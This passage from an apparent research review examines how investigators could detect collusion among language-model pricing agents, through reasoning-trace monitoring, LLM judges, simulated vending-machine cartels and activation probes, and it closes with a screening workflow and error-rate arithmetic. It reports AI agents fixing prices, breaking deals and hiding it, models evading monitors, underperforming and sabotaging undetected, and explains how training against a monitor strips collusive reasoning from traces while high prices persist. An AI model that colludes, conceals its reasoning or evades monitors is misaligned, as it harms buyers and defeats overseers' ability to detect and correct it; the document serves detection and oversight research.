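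The correction leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, but it puts Haiku close to the Nash level and Mistral below it. It also affects the comparison between two-firm and three-firm markets, because the three-firm benchmarks were already nearly right. Lee and Park report that collusion weakened in all three commercial models when a third firm entered. With the corrected benchmarks, GPT-5's index barely changes when the third firm enters, and Haiku's goes up.

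### Why faithfulness did not track collusion

Sonnet earned the most and had one of the lowest structural faithfulness scores, while GPT-5 had the highest score and still earned more than Nash profits. Lee and Park conclude that collusion and faithfulness are separate properties. They report a rank correlation of −0.30 between the profit index and structural faithfulness across the nine models, but the figures in their own table give +0.50. Neither correlation is significant. With only nine models, the correlation would have to be about 0.70 in either direction to pass the usual test, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

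The choice of variables would also weaken any link with collusion. The language model that read the traces looked for eight variables, including long-term strategy and the risk of a price war. Lee and Park left these two out of the main comparison because they have no counterpart in the sales data. Many of the other six concern how the market works. An agent that correctly writes that a higher price reduces its sales gets credit for faithfulness whether it is competing or colluding.

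The method also tends to mark traces from stable collusion as unfaithful, even when everything in them is true, because a price that never moves can't help to predict anything. In one three-firm run, the Sonnet agents' traces referred to every rival, but the price data contained only one of the six possible links between firms. Lee and Park count the other five as unfaithful. In a representative run, however, Sonnet's prices settled near the joint-profit price within 20 rounds, so the agents may have been watching their rivals closely and finding no reason to react. GPT-5's prices went through a price war and a recovery, which gave the test plenty of movement to work with, and all six links appeared in five of its six runs.

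The rank correlation between the intent gap and profit in the table is −0.80, so the models that earned more also tended to have smaller gaps. But this supports only limited conclusions, because the gap compares shares of rounds and ignores which rounds they were. An agent that writes about cooperation in the first half of a run and raises its price in the second half could have a gap of zero. Two firms that both charge 1.925 for 300 rounds would count as neutral throughout, and they would also have a gap of zero if their traces never mentioned cooperation or competition.

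### Could a reader have noticed?

In the full title of their paper, Lee and Park claim that monitoring traces "cannot detect collusion", but they conclude only that such monitoring is not enough by itself. The evidence supports the milder claim much better, because they never ran a monitor. They measured whether traces were faithful and whether profits were high, but not how often someone reading the traces would have flagged the right markets, so they report neither recall nor a false-positive rate.

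Lee and Park's results on intent suggest that someone reading the traces could have caught some of the high-priced agents. They found that when the Claude models stated a cooperative intent, their prices matched it, and they accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the reasoning alone. A crude monitor that flagged every model with cooperative language in its traces would have caught both Claude models and cleared the six open models, none of which used any. Lee and Park don't say whether it would have caught GPT-5.

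This monitor might only be separating large commercial models from small open ones. A better test would compare runs of one model. Haiku's recalculated profit index averaged 0.49 with the profit-oriented prompt and −0.32 with the prompt that mentioned attracting customers. The monitor would have some value if cooperative language was much more common in the profit-oriented runs, but if it was equally common in both, the monitor would only be detecting Haiku's writing style.

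It is also unclear which of these markets a monitor should flag. Lee and Park define collusion by profit, and their published prompts omit the agent's unit cost and the number of units it sold. An agent could easily settle on a poor price without this information, and several of the open models priced below cost. If a GPT-5 agent charged too much because it never found a profitable price cut, an accurate trace would contain no sign of collusion, and it would be wrong to count the monitor's decision not to flag it as a failure.

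### Judges that looked for the wrong thing

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports a more direct experiment that did run monitors. The researchers used a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the two-firm market and changed the agents' behaviour by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it writes. The profit index was 0.01 under the strongest steering towards competition and 0.78 under the strongest steering towards collusion. They then showed the traces to another copy of the model and asked whether the agent was colluding. The average probability of a "yes" stayed between 32 and 34 percent at every steering strength.

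Six other language models also scored the traces, and the paper reports no significant overall relationship between their scores and the steering. It concludes that steering changed the agents' behaviour without changing the meaning of their reasoning.

The individual judges' scores suggest otherwise. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama-3.3-70B gave an average suspicion score of 7.60 to the most competitive agents and 3.22 to the most collusive, and its scores fell steadily in between. The intervals are narrow enough that it must have scored almost every competitive run as more suspicious than almost every collusive one. Its AUROC for collusion would be near 0, which is as informative as an AUROC near 1 once the investigator reverses the scores. The traces clearly changed with the steering, but the judge scored the change in the wrong direction.

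This may be because the judges counted price matching as collusion. One passage they considered collusive, quoted in the paper, was "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price". The agent in either invented trace above could have written that. A judge that treats all matching as collusion can't distinguish competitive parallel pricing from restraint, so asking the judges about the two claims in the coding scheme might have worked better. Nobody seems to have tried this on the steered traces.

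The judges did detect explicit instructions to collude. When the prompt included one, the DeepSeek judge's average score rose from 3.42 to 6.35, and the profit index rose from 0.44 to 0.61. Finding an instruction that the agent repeats in its trace is easier than finding tacit collusion, but it would still catch a firm careless enough to write one.

Steering is also an unusual way to produce collusion. When someone alters a model's activations, its reasoning traces can fail to match its prices, but an agent that reached high prices by itself might describe its reasons more accurately.

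### Cartels in writing

Some agents have written openly about price coordination. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which several models operate competing vending machines and can email each other. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the simulation that raised bottled water to $3, and it wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors.

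In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The models' emails are better evidence of a difference, because Fable 5's were more than twice as likely to be about coordination as Opus 4.8's.

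What agents write doesn't always match the prices they set. In the run that Andon Labs published in July 2026, the models bought drinks at $1.50, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the others accepted and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, still 64 cents above wholesale. A coder would call this collusion based on the proposal alone, but undercutting based on the price change alone.

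Claude Opus 5 breached agreements 11 times in that run, Sol twice and Kimi K3 once, according to TechFeed, which relays TechCrunch's figures. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which sellers sent each other messages proposing minimum prices, and a language model rated how illegal the messages looked. One seller, running on DeepSeek R1, got the maximum score in a game where it proposed a minimum of $66 and gave its cost as $65. A prosecutor would be interested in the wording, but a $1 margin would do buyers little harm.

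Most of this evidence comes from messages that agents sent each other to coordinate. Agents that collude tacitly through prices do not need to exchange messages, so the only text to inspect is what each writes for itself. The simulated cartels therefore show that current models will describe price-fixing in plain language when they do it openly, but provide much less evidence of how often a trace would expose tacit collusion.

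### How far to trust a trace

Outside pricing, researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint must have influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its trace. Lee and Park cite work by Yanda Chen and co-authors in which the rate at which reasoning models acknowledged such hints was often below 20 percent. An investigator can test pricing agents the same way by changing one item in a saved context, such as the rival's last price. If the agent's own price changes, the investigator checks whether the agent mentions that item in its trace.

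OpenAI has reported that monitors can learn less from its newest model's traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths. Forkast, a trade outlet, puts the models' control over their traces at 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra.

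OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which the researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI suggests that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

That last point is less reassuring for pricing. Keeping a price at 1.78 because the rival did the same last round takes very little reasoning, and a capable model might not need to write any of it down. If a firm has instructed its agent not to discuss competitors, an agent with greater control over its trace could also obey and keep charging the same price. None of these tests involved pricing, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

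Traces can also contain signs that the agent has realised it is in a sandbox. OpenAI searches for reasoning about how a model expects to be graded or monitored, and an investigator could do the same during a deviation test. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on 9 September, stresses that this measures only what the model writes down, so a trace that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one.

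Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs its computation through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes each word. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning was completely opaque. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called trace monitoring valuable but "fragile".

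### Hidden traces and trained ones

An investigator may not get the original trace. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model, which can easily omit the one sentence about a price war that the investigator needs. Others return only the final answer. Asking the model to explain its price in the reply doesn't solve this, because the explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the price. Lee and Park's results for GPT-5 have this weakness, since OpenAI does not give users that model's full reasoning and they had to rely on its replies. An authority with legal powers could ask the provider for the original traces, if the provider or the firm has kept them.

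Training against a monitor can make traces even less useful. Suppose a developer trains pricing agents in the standard market, rewarding profit and subtracting 0.15 whenever a monitor finds collusive reasoning in the trace. An agent that holds its price at 1.78 and explains why in its trace gets a reward of 0.323 − 0.15, or 0.173. It would get 0.223 by competing, and 0.323 by holding its price at 1.78 without the explanation. Training would therefore tend to remove the explanation and leave the price unchanged. The monitor would then flag far fewer traces, although buyers would be paying the same price as before.

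Penalising the price itself would avoid this problem, but it requires a good estimate of the competitive price. A developer can also keep the monitor out of training and use it only for checks. This protection is incomplete, because a developer who repeatedly discards the versions the monitor flags and releases the ones it passes is still selecting for traces that don't reveal collusion. An investigator who relies on traces should therefore ask the developer whether any monitor's results affected training or the choice of which version to release.

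## Probing the agents' activations

A reasoning trace can leave out the reason for a price, but the model still has to compute the price. An investigator with access to the model can record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to look for signs of collusion in them. Probes have scored almost perfectly in tests on language models that colluded secretly in committee meetings. Later experiments suggest that these probes mostly detected an instruction to collude, which tacitly colluding pricing agents may never receive.

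### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the list has 5,120 numbers. Each token's numbers depend on all the text before it, so the numbers at the end of a message can carry information about the whole message, the earlier conversation and the agent's instructions.

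An investigator builds a probe as follows:

1. Run the agents and save everything each one reads and writes.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each message, usually from layers near the middle of the model.
3. Label each message as collusive or innocent.
4. Rescale each activation to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit a logistic regression, which finds weights that separate the two labels.
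5. Score a new message by multiplying its activations by these weights and adding up the results.
6. Combine the scores of all the agents in the group, and flag the group if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model had only two activations, and the fitted weights were 0.8 and 0.6. A message with rescaled activations of 2 and 1 would score 2.2, and one with 0.5 and −1 would score −0.2. With thousands of activations and a few hundred examples, a classifier can perfectly separate almost any two groups, even randomly labeled ones, so only its results on new scenarios are informative.

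An investigator can combine the agents' scores in several ways. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4. The simplest method takes the highest score, 2.1. An investigator who knows that two agents are colluding can subtract the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, which gives 2.0. If the number of colluders is unknown, a scan can try every group of suspects. It divides the gap between the suspects' average and everyone else's by √(1/suspects + 1/others), so that groups of different sizes are comparable. The result is 1.39 for the top agent alone, 2.00 for the top two and 1.50 for the top three, so the scan selects the top two.

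Methods that compare agents within a group need at least one honest agent. If both agents in a two-firm market collude and their probe scores are 2.1 and 1.9, the gap between them is only 0.2. The highest score looks suspicious only when compared with scores from other markets, so a pricing probe would need good data on how agents score when they compete.

### Near-perfect results on secret collusion

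*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for probes. In its main tasks, four copies of a language model form a committee and vote between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Each of the 50 scenarios, which cover 17 fields, runs twice. In one run, two agents receive a private instruction to push the worse option without revealing why, and they agree on tactics in a private channel. In the other, all four agents are honest.

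The researchers trained a probe on the collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and showed some sign of coordinating. There were 36 such runs, with 144 agents. They tested the probe on fields left out of its training data, and then on two sets of unfamiliar tasks. The first set has 72 runs in six settings, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. The second has 40 blackjack games. In half of the games, one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual conversation, using a code the pair has just invented.

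The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among five ways of combining the agents' information. Three use the agents' scores. They are the highest score, the gap between the top two scores and the rest, and a classifier based on the spread and average of the scores. The other two are a classifier based on all four agents' activations and the average similarity between those activations.

| Model | Committees | Six new settings | Blackjack |
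|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

(The GPT-OSS figures for new settings cover only three of the six, because in the others every attempt at collusion ended in refusal or failed the researchers' checks.)

Rose and colleagues emphasise that the best method reaches at least 0.99 on blackjack with every model, but which method is best varies. For GPT-OSS on blackjack, similarity between agents gives 0.99 and the gap between scores gives 0.40. For Qwen in the six new settings, the gap is the best of the five methods and similarity is no better than chance. An investigator choosing a method in advance should expect a result somewhere within these ranges.

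AUROC also makes the probes look more useful than they would be in practice. With Llama, the best method found only 38 percent of the collusion runs in the new settings at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. That figure is rough because there are at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of at least 2.8 percent.

The blackjack games show where a probe could have an advantage over a reader. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 20 colluding pairs from their conversation with no false alarms, but only after seeing examples of similar signalling. It caught 11 when its examples came from the committee tasks, as the probe's training data did.

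Rose and colleagues knew that a probe might just be detecting the colluders' prompts, so they put the instruction to collude only in the system prompt, the text that sets an agent's role, and gave all four agents the same final question. They also trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But the activations at the end of a message still depend on the system prompt, and none of the agents in that check had received the instruction. The runs in which agents received the instruction and refused would have been a better control, but the researchers had discarded them.

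### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added the missing control. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and groups of three to eight agents. Their main dataset has 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent discussions. In 300 of the innocent discussions, some agents get the colluders' instruction plus a sentence saying they have decided against colluding, and they tell their would-be partners so. In another 600, agents have a private channel but use it honestly.

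A probe built in the NARCBench way could not separate colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as chance.

The same thing happened with AcMAS, a detector of compromised agents from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It averages the final-layer activations of agents that are behaving normally, and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. It therefore needs no examples of collusion. The paper reports an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.94 when agents act in rounds. Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild AcMAS because its code isn't public. Their version flagged 88 percent of colluders, 85 percent of refusers, 76 percent of honest coordinators and 19 percent of agents with no special instruction. A pricing version might flag an agent just because a supplier had doubled the agent's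 costs.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained what they call a hard-negative probe, whose innocent examples include refusers and honest coordinators. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86 percent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence recording the refusal, and the probe might have been detecting that sentence. To check, the researchers deleted the instruction, the refusal and the private messages, and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

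The probe's score fell less in three replications, to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with a Mistral model. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that most of the signal comes from the instruction. That fits their main result, but in the replications the probe kept about half of its advantage over chance.

Another result supports the same conclusion. Some agents were told to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The hard-negative probe still flagged 59 percent of these runs, compared with 90 percent when the colluders acted and 5 percent when agents refused.

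### Easy clues

A probe can also score well because the data contain the outcome. If researchers count collusion as successful only when every colluder votes for the target, and score the discussion after the vote, a rule that flags any vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990. The same rule detects nothing before the vote, so Mohsin and Rahman score every attempt at that point, whether or not it succeeds.

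They say that NARCBench's committee results have this problem. The current version of the NARCBench paper is inconsistent about when activations were recorded. One appendix describes recording them during the three rounds of discussion, and another at the vote.

A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size separated colluders from agents without special instructions with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54.

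In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The best text monitor of the agents' public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5 percent of attempts. The probe did much better, but it could draw on a private instruction that the public conversation didn't contain, so its lead is weak evidence of how well text monitors work.

### Detecting a choice

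To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction and told them that following it was their choice. They trained a decision probe to separate 674 clear joiners from 560 refusers. All the agents had the same prompt, so the probe could not separate the two groups by recognising the prompt. Its AUROC on new scenarios was 0.98. With the instruction and private messages deleted, its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the hard-negative probe.

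Mohsin and Rahman take this as evidence that the activations contain the agent's decision, but neither test shows that a probe can detect a decision the agent never put into words. In the test that gave 0.73, the private text had been removed and the model was processing a finished public message in an honest agent's context, so any remaining difference must come from what the agent wrote. In the test that gave 0.98, the context still included private messages in which many joiners had agreed to take part.

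The decision probe is also a weak detector. With the instruction still in the context, it caught only 19 percent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, rising to 45 percent after the researchers added more innocent examples to its training data. Adding more joiners didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind.

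### A goal without an instruction

Mohsin and Rahman also trained the goal into the model's weights. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-14B on messages from agents that had colluded, after deleting the instruction, and another on messages from honest coordinators. They ran both in ten new scenarios where no prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, agents running the collusive version voted for the target 96 percent of the time, and agents running the honest version never did.

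The hard-negative probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. Both probes still worked on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. A stricter cut also excluded anything written after a private argument for the target. On the remaining messages, the hard-negative probe still scored 0.970, but the decision probe fell to 0.668.

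This is encouraging for cases where a pricing vendor has fine-tuned its model, since the prompt could show no sign of collusion. But the alarms were much less reliable than the ranking. At a threshold meant to give 1 percent false alarms, the hard-negative probe flagged every collusive run, but also 21 percent of the honest fine-tuned runs and 28 percent of runs with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the collusive runs. Mohsin and Rahman also caution that the probes may have detected some other trace of the training messages, such as their style.

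The table sets out how far each comparison can support a claim about collusion.

| Comparison | What a high AUROC can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and agents without the instruction | Their activations differ | Whether the probe detects the instruction, the goal or the decision |
| Colluders and refusers with the same instruction | The probe detects more than the instruction | Whether it detects the decision or the sentence recording the refusal |
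| The same, with the private text deleted | Their public messages differ | Whether the probe can detect an unwritten decision |
| Joiners and refusers with identical prompts | The probe detects the choice or the agent's words about it | Which of the two it detects |
| Collusive and honest fine-tuning | The probe can work without an instruction | Whether it detects a goal or another trace of training |
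| Any groups, scored after the vote | They voted differently | Whether the probe would have worked earlier |

### From committees to prices

No published study appears to have trained a probe on language-model pricing agents or examined them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that researchers can try to interpret, though the field is new and moves quickly, so one may exist. The closest work is the steering experiment described in the previous section, which showed that changing a model's activations can change its prices. Agents that reach high prices without steering may do so through different activations. Investigators don't need to probe Q-learning agents, because they can inspect the agents' price tables directly.

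The committee results may not carry over to tacit collusion, which can develop without any instruction. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on a task in which two agents check each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by the researchers' definition, and a language-model judge found that the agents wrote about doing so in only two of those rounds. Three of the five methods performed at chance, while the two that used the full activations reached 0.64 and 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on released episodes of uninstructed collusion from the same line of research.

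Rose and colleagues say they don't know whether these agents colluded deliberately or just judged the work badly. Developers of a pricing probe would have the same difficulty telling collusion from learning failure, and adding more examples with doubtful labels would not resolve it.

The existing pricing experiments would be poor training data. Fish and colleagues' P1 and P2 agents, for example, had different instructions as well as different prices, so a probe could separate them perfectly by recognising the wording of the instructions. Comparing markets with the same instruction would avoid this, but Garra's repeat with DeepSeek had only 21 markets for each instruction, far too few to train or test a probe.

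Price history is a second shortcut. A pricing agent usually sees its recent prices, so an agent in a market at 1.78 has that number in its context many times. A probe that detected the number would separate high-priced markets from competitive ones perfectly, but so would a rule that flags prices above 1.60. Such a probe would only be detecting an outcome already in the agent's context.

Keppo and colleagues doubt that investigators need to look inside the model. They argue that authorities can't verify how human executives reason either, and that enforcement against tacit collusion targets conduct. A forced-deviation test already measures conduct, so a probe would have to offer something the test doesn't. It might make it practical to monitor every round in a live market, or catch an agent that competes in a sandbox but colludes in the live market.

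### Control cases for a pricing probe

A valid test must include markets without collusion that share each feature of collusive markets that a probe might use as a shortcut. The cases below use the standard two-firm market unless the table lists a different one.

| Case | Told to collude? | Price | How to produce it | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | no | 1.78 | Uninstructed agents that punish price cuts in a deviation test | none: the probe should flag it |
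| Refusal | yes | 1.47 | Agents that may choose whether to follow an instruction to collude, and compete | Detecting the instruction |
| Parallel pricing, shared costs | no | 1.78 | Competing agents whose common supplier charges 1.35 | Detecting a high price |
| Parallel pricing, same cost as the colluders | no | 1.78 | Competing agents whose buyers are less sensitive to price | Detecting a low cost or a high margin |
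| Learning failure | no | 1.78 | Agents that never saw a price cut pay off | Detecting a price that could profitably be lower |
| Ordinary competition | no | 1.47 | Uninstructed agents that settle at the Nash price | none: the basic comparison |

The investigator should also include agents that follow the instruction to collude. If a probe flags these agents and the refusers but misses the tacit colluders, it is detecting the instruction. If it flags both kinds of colluders but not the refusers, it is more likely to be detecting collusive conduct.

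Shared costs should change during the experiment in both the collusive and the competitive markets. Otherwise the probe could learn to treat a cost change as a sign of competition. Even with this control, the probe could distinguish the agents by their costs or margins. At a price of 1.78, a competing agent with a cost of 1.35 has a smaller margin than a colluding agent with a cost of 1, and each agent's cost normally appears in its prompt.

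The case with less sensitive buyers removes that clue. If μ is 0.457 instead of 0.25 and each product's quality is 2.18 instead of 2, the Nash price at a cost of 1 is 1.78. Each firm then sells to 41.4 percent of buyers and earns 0.323, the same as two colluding firms in the standard market. The markets differ at other prices. If one firm cuts its price to 1.61, it earns 0.309 in the market with less sensitive buyers and 0.355 in the standard one.

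If the two agents in this example had the same notes and their records contained only rounds at 1.78, they would receive identical text. If they also ran on the same model, their activations would be identical until they began to write, and no probe could tell them apart before then. Any difference has to come from the earlier price experiments, the agents' notes, what they write next or their weights. The investigator should therefore give an ordinary text classifier the same history, notes and trace, and check whether the probe does better.

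To produce a learning failure, the investigator could supply a history in which the agent tried 1.61 only once, when its rival was charging an unusually low price. To help confirm the label, the investigator can tell a separate copy of the agent that 1.61 would now earn more than 1.78. An agent that had overlooked the price cut should make it, while a colluder that already expected retaliation should stay at 1.78. If the investigator adds that the rival will stay at 1.78 whatever happens, the colluder should cut too. This check isn't conclusive, because the information about profit might prompt an agent to think about retaliation for the first time.

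The labels should not come from the price or the trace alone, since the probe would learn to reproduce the errors of those methods. Researchers could reasonably disagree about how to label a market where the rival responds weakly to a price cut, so it would be sensible to exclude such markets from training but report how the probe scores them.

### How many markets, and which threshold

To show with 95 percent confidence that a probe's false-positive rate is below 1 percent, researchers would need to test it on about 300 markets without collusion and get no false alarms. They would need about 300 such markets for each control case, and each market counts once, regardless of how many rounds or agents it has.

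Researchers should also report the false-positive rate separately for each case. Suppose a probe flags 1 percent of 900 ordinary competitors and 60 percent of 100 learning failures. Its overall false-positive rate is 6.9 percent, which hides the 60 percent rate for learning failures. Excluding the learning failures would lower the overall rate to 1 percent without improving the probe.

A probe threshold set in one market may not work in another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the hard-negative probe between committees and code review, it still ranked the cases well, but its false-positive rate rose from the intended 1 percent to 2.5 percent in one direction and 4 percent in the other. Investigators should therefore test a pricing probe on new wordings, currencies and demand conditions, and reset its threshold using markets without collusion that are otherwise like the one under investigation.

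Agents may also try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was examining their activations, the probe's recall at a fixed threshold fell from 87 to 71 percent. It fell to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. They didn't test agents trained against the probe, which might be harder to catch.

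Finally, the investigator can check whether the model uses what the probe detects. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, collusion succeeded 26 percent of the time instead of 41 percent. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. In a pricing version of this test, erasing the direction should lower the colluders' prices from 1.78 towards 1.47, while competing agents whose Nash price is 1.78 should keep charging it. If both groups cut their prices, the direction probably represents high prices in general.

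### Getting access to a rival's model

A probe requires access to the model's internal computations, and a pricing firm almost never has that access for a rival's agent. Rose and colleagues list four parties that have access: a company running its own group of agents, evaluators testing a model before release, anyone running an open-weight model, and a provider monitoring its own closed model. A firm that rents a closed model can't probe even its own agent unless the provider allows it.

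An authority can regenerate activations that the firms didn't record if it has the model's weights and the complete text that the agent received and wrote. It runs the model on that text again, as Mohsin and Rahman do. For an unmodified open-weight model, the firm's logs and the public weights would be enough. If the firm or its vendor fine-tuned the model, the authority would need that exact version. These papers don't address whether the authority could legally compel anyone to supply it.

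Two firms with different models would also need two probes, because each model has its own activations. Rose and colleagues tried a Qwen probe on a larger GPT-OSS model and had to cut the 5,120 activations to 2,880 to make them fit. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, with only four agents to detect.

Access to the agents' activations is simplest when both firms rent the same closed model, because the provider could run one probe on both agents. But the provider would be checking whether its own product had raised its customers' prices, so an authority would want to choose the control cases itself and keep some of them secret.

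## Combining the tests and judging an alarm

An investigation should start with screens, because an authority can run them on thousands of markets using prices alone. The tests that follow are increasingly expensive and intrusive, so the result of each should justify running the next. Activation probes should come last, because they need more access than any other method and seem to have no track record on pricing agents.

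### A working order

1. Screen prices or bids for a pattern chosen in advance. If nothing stands out, stop, except in a small random sample of unflagged markets, which will show how much the screen misses. A suspicious pattern justifies collecting cost data.
2. Control for shared costs, and look for shared software or a shared owner. Stop if costs explain both the pattern and the level of prices. Explaining the pattern alone isn't enough, because a cartel's prices also follow costs. If the firms share a vendor, find out what data each gives it.
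3. Compare each seller's prices with its own best response, using a conduct test or calibrated regret. Stop if every seller comes close at a realistic cost. A gap too large to be sampling error justifies demanding the software.
4. Force a price cut in a sandbox. If the cut pays even after the rival responds, the high price is probably a learning failure, and the authority should look for a remedy rather than a conspiracy. Go on if the cut would have paid without the response, loses money with it, and provokes more than a self-interested reply.
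5. Read the agents' instructions, messages and reasoning traces. An instruction to coordinate, or a message proposing it to a rival, is evidence that lawyers can use directly. Finding neither doesn't clear the agents.
6. Probe the activations, but only with a probe that has passed the control cases in the previous section. For now this step is research.

Long before step 5, investigators should ask firms to preserve records, because firms rewrite instructions and providers retire models. The request will alert the firms, which may quietly replace their agents. A record of public prices from before and after the request will at least show whether pricing changed.

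### Why most alarms can be false

In an illustrative example, an authority screens 4,000 markets, of which 200 (5 percent) are collusive. The screen has 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate, so it flags 160 collusive markets and 190 of the 3,800 others. Only 46 percent of its 350 alarms are correct.

The authority then runs a second test, with 70 percent recall and a 10 percent false-positive rate, on the flagged markets. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, 112 collusive markets and 19 innocent ones remain flagged, and 85 percent of the alarms are right. But the two tests together miss 88 of the 200 collusive markets.

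These results depend heavily on how common collusion is, which nobody knows for markets with pricing agents. Only 14 percent of the screen's alarms would be right if 1 percent of markets were collusive, compared with 80 percent if 20 percent of markets were.

When collusion is rare, reducing false positives raises the share of correct alarms more than finding extra cases does. Perfect recall would raise that share from 46 to 51 percent, while a false-positive rate of 1 percent would raise it to 81 percent. This is a good argument for what Chassang and Ortner call safe tests. Given enough data, competing firms are almost certain to pass these tests whatever the economic conditions, although failing one doesn't prove collusion.

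Chassang and Ortner also express legal standards of proof as odds, which makes the example easier to compare with what a court needs. Each test multiplies the odds of collusion by its recall divided by its false-positive rate:

odds after both tests = (5/95) × (80/5) × (70/10) = 5.9

The odds are 0.84 after the screen alone. The usual civil standard requires odds of at least 1, the stricter "clear and convincing" standard roughly 2, and the criminal standard roughly 10. The screen alone would meet none of these, while both tests together would meet the two civil standards. However, these are the odds of whatever the tests detect. If they detect tacit collusion, the odds that the firms made an illegal agreement could be much lower.

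### When both tests make the same mistake

The 85 percent figure assumes that the second test repeats only a tenth of the screen's false alarms. It will repeat more if both tests share a source of error. For example, if the investigator doesn't know that a supplier has raised both firms' costs, the screen and a regret audit based on the old cost will both flag the high price.

The table shows the effect of increasing the overlap while the second test's recall stays at 70 percent and its false-positive rate stays at 10 percent across all 4,000 markets.

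| Share of the screen's false alarms that the second test repeats | Innocent markets still flagged | Collusive markets still flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (unrelated errors) | 19 | 112 | 85 percent |
| 30 percent | 57 | 112 | 66 percent |
| 50 percent | 95 | 112 | 54 percent |
| 70 percent | 133 | 112 | 46 percent |
| 100 percent | 190 | 112 | 37 percent |

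At 70 percent the second test is useless, because it clears innocent and collusive markets at the same rate, and above 70 percent it does harm. If the two tests also missed the same collusive markets, 140 would remain in the bottom row instead of 112, but only 42 percent of the alarms would be right. Nobody could spot this from error rates measured separately for each test.

The second test should therefore be vulnerable to different mistakes from the first. A regret audit adds little to a conduct test if both rely on the same cost estimate. A forced-deviation test is a better choice if the agents get their true costs from the firms' records. It can also identify learning failures that both price-based tests would flag.

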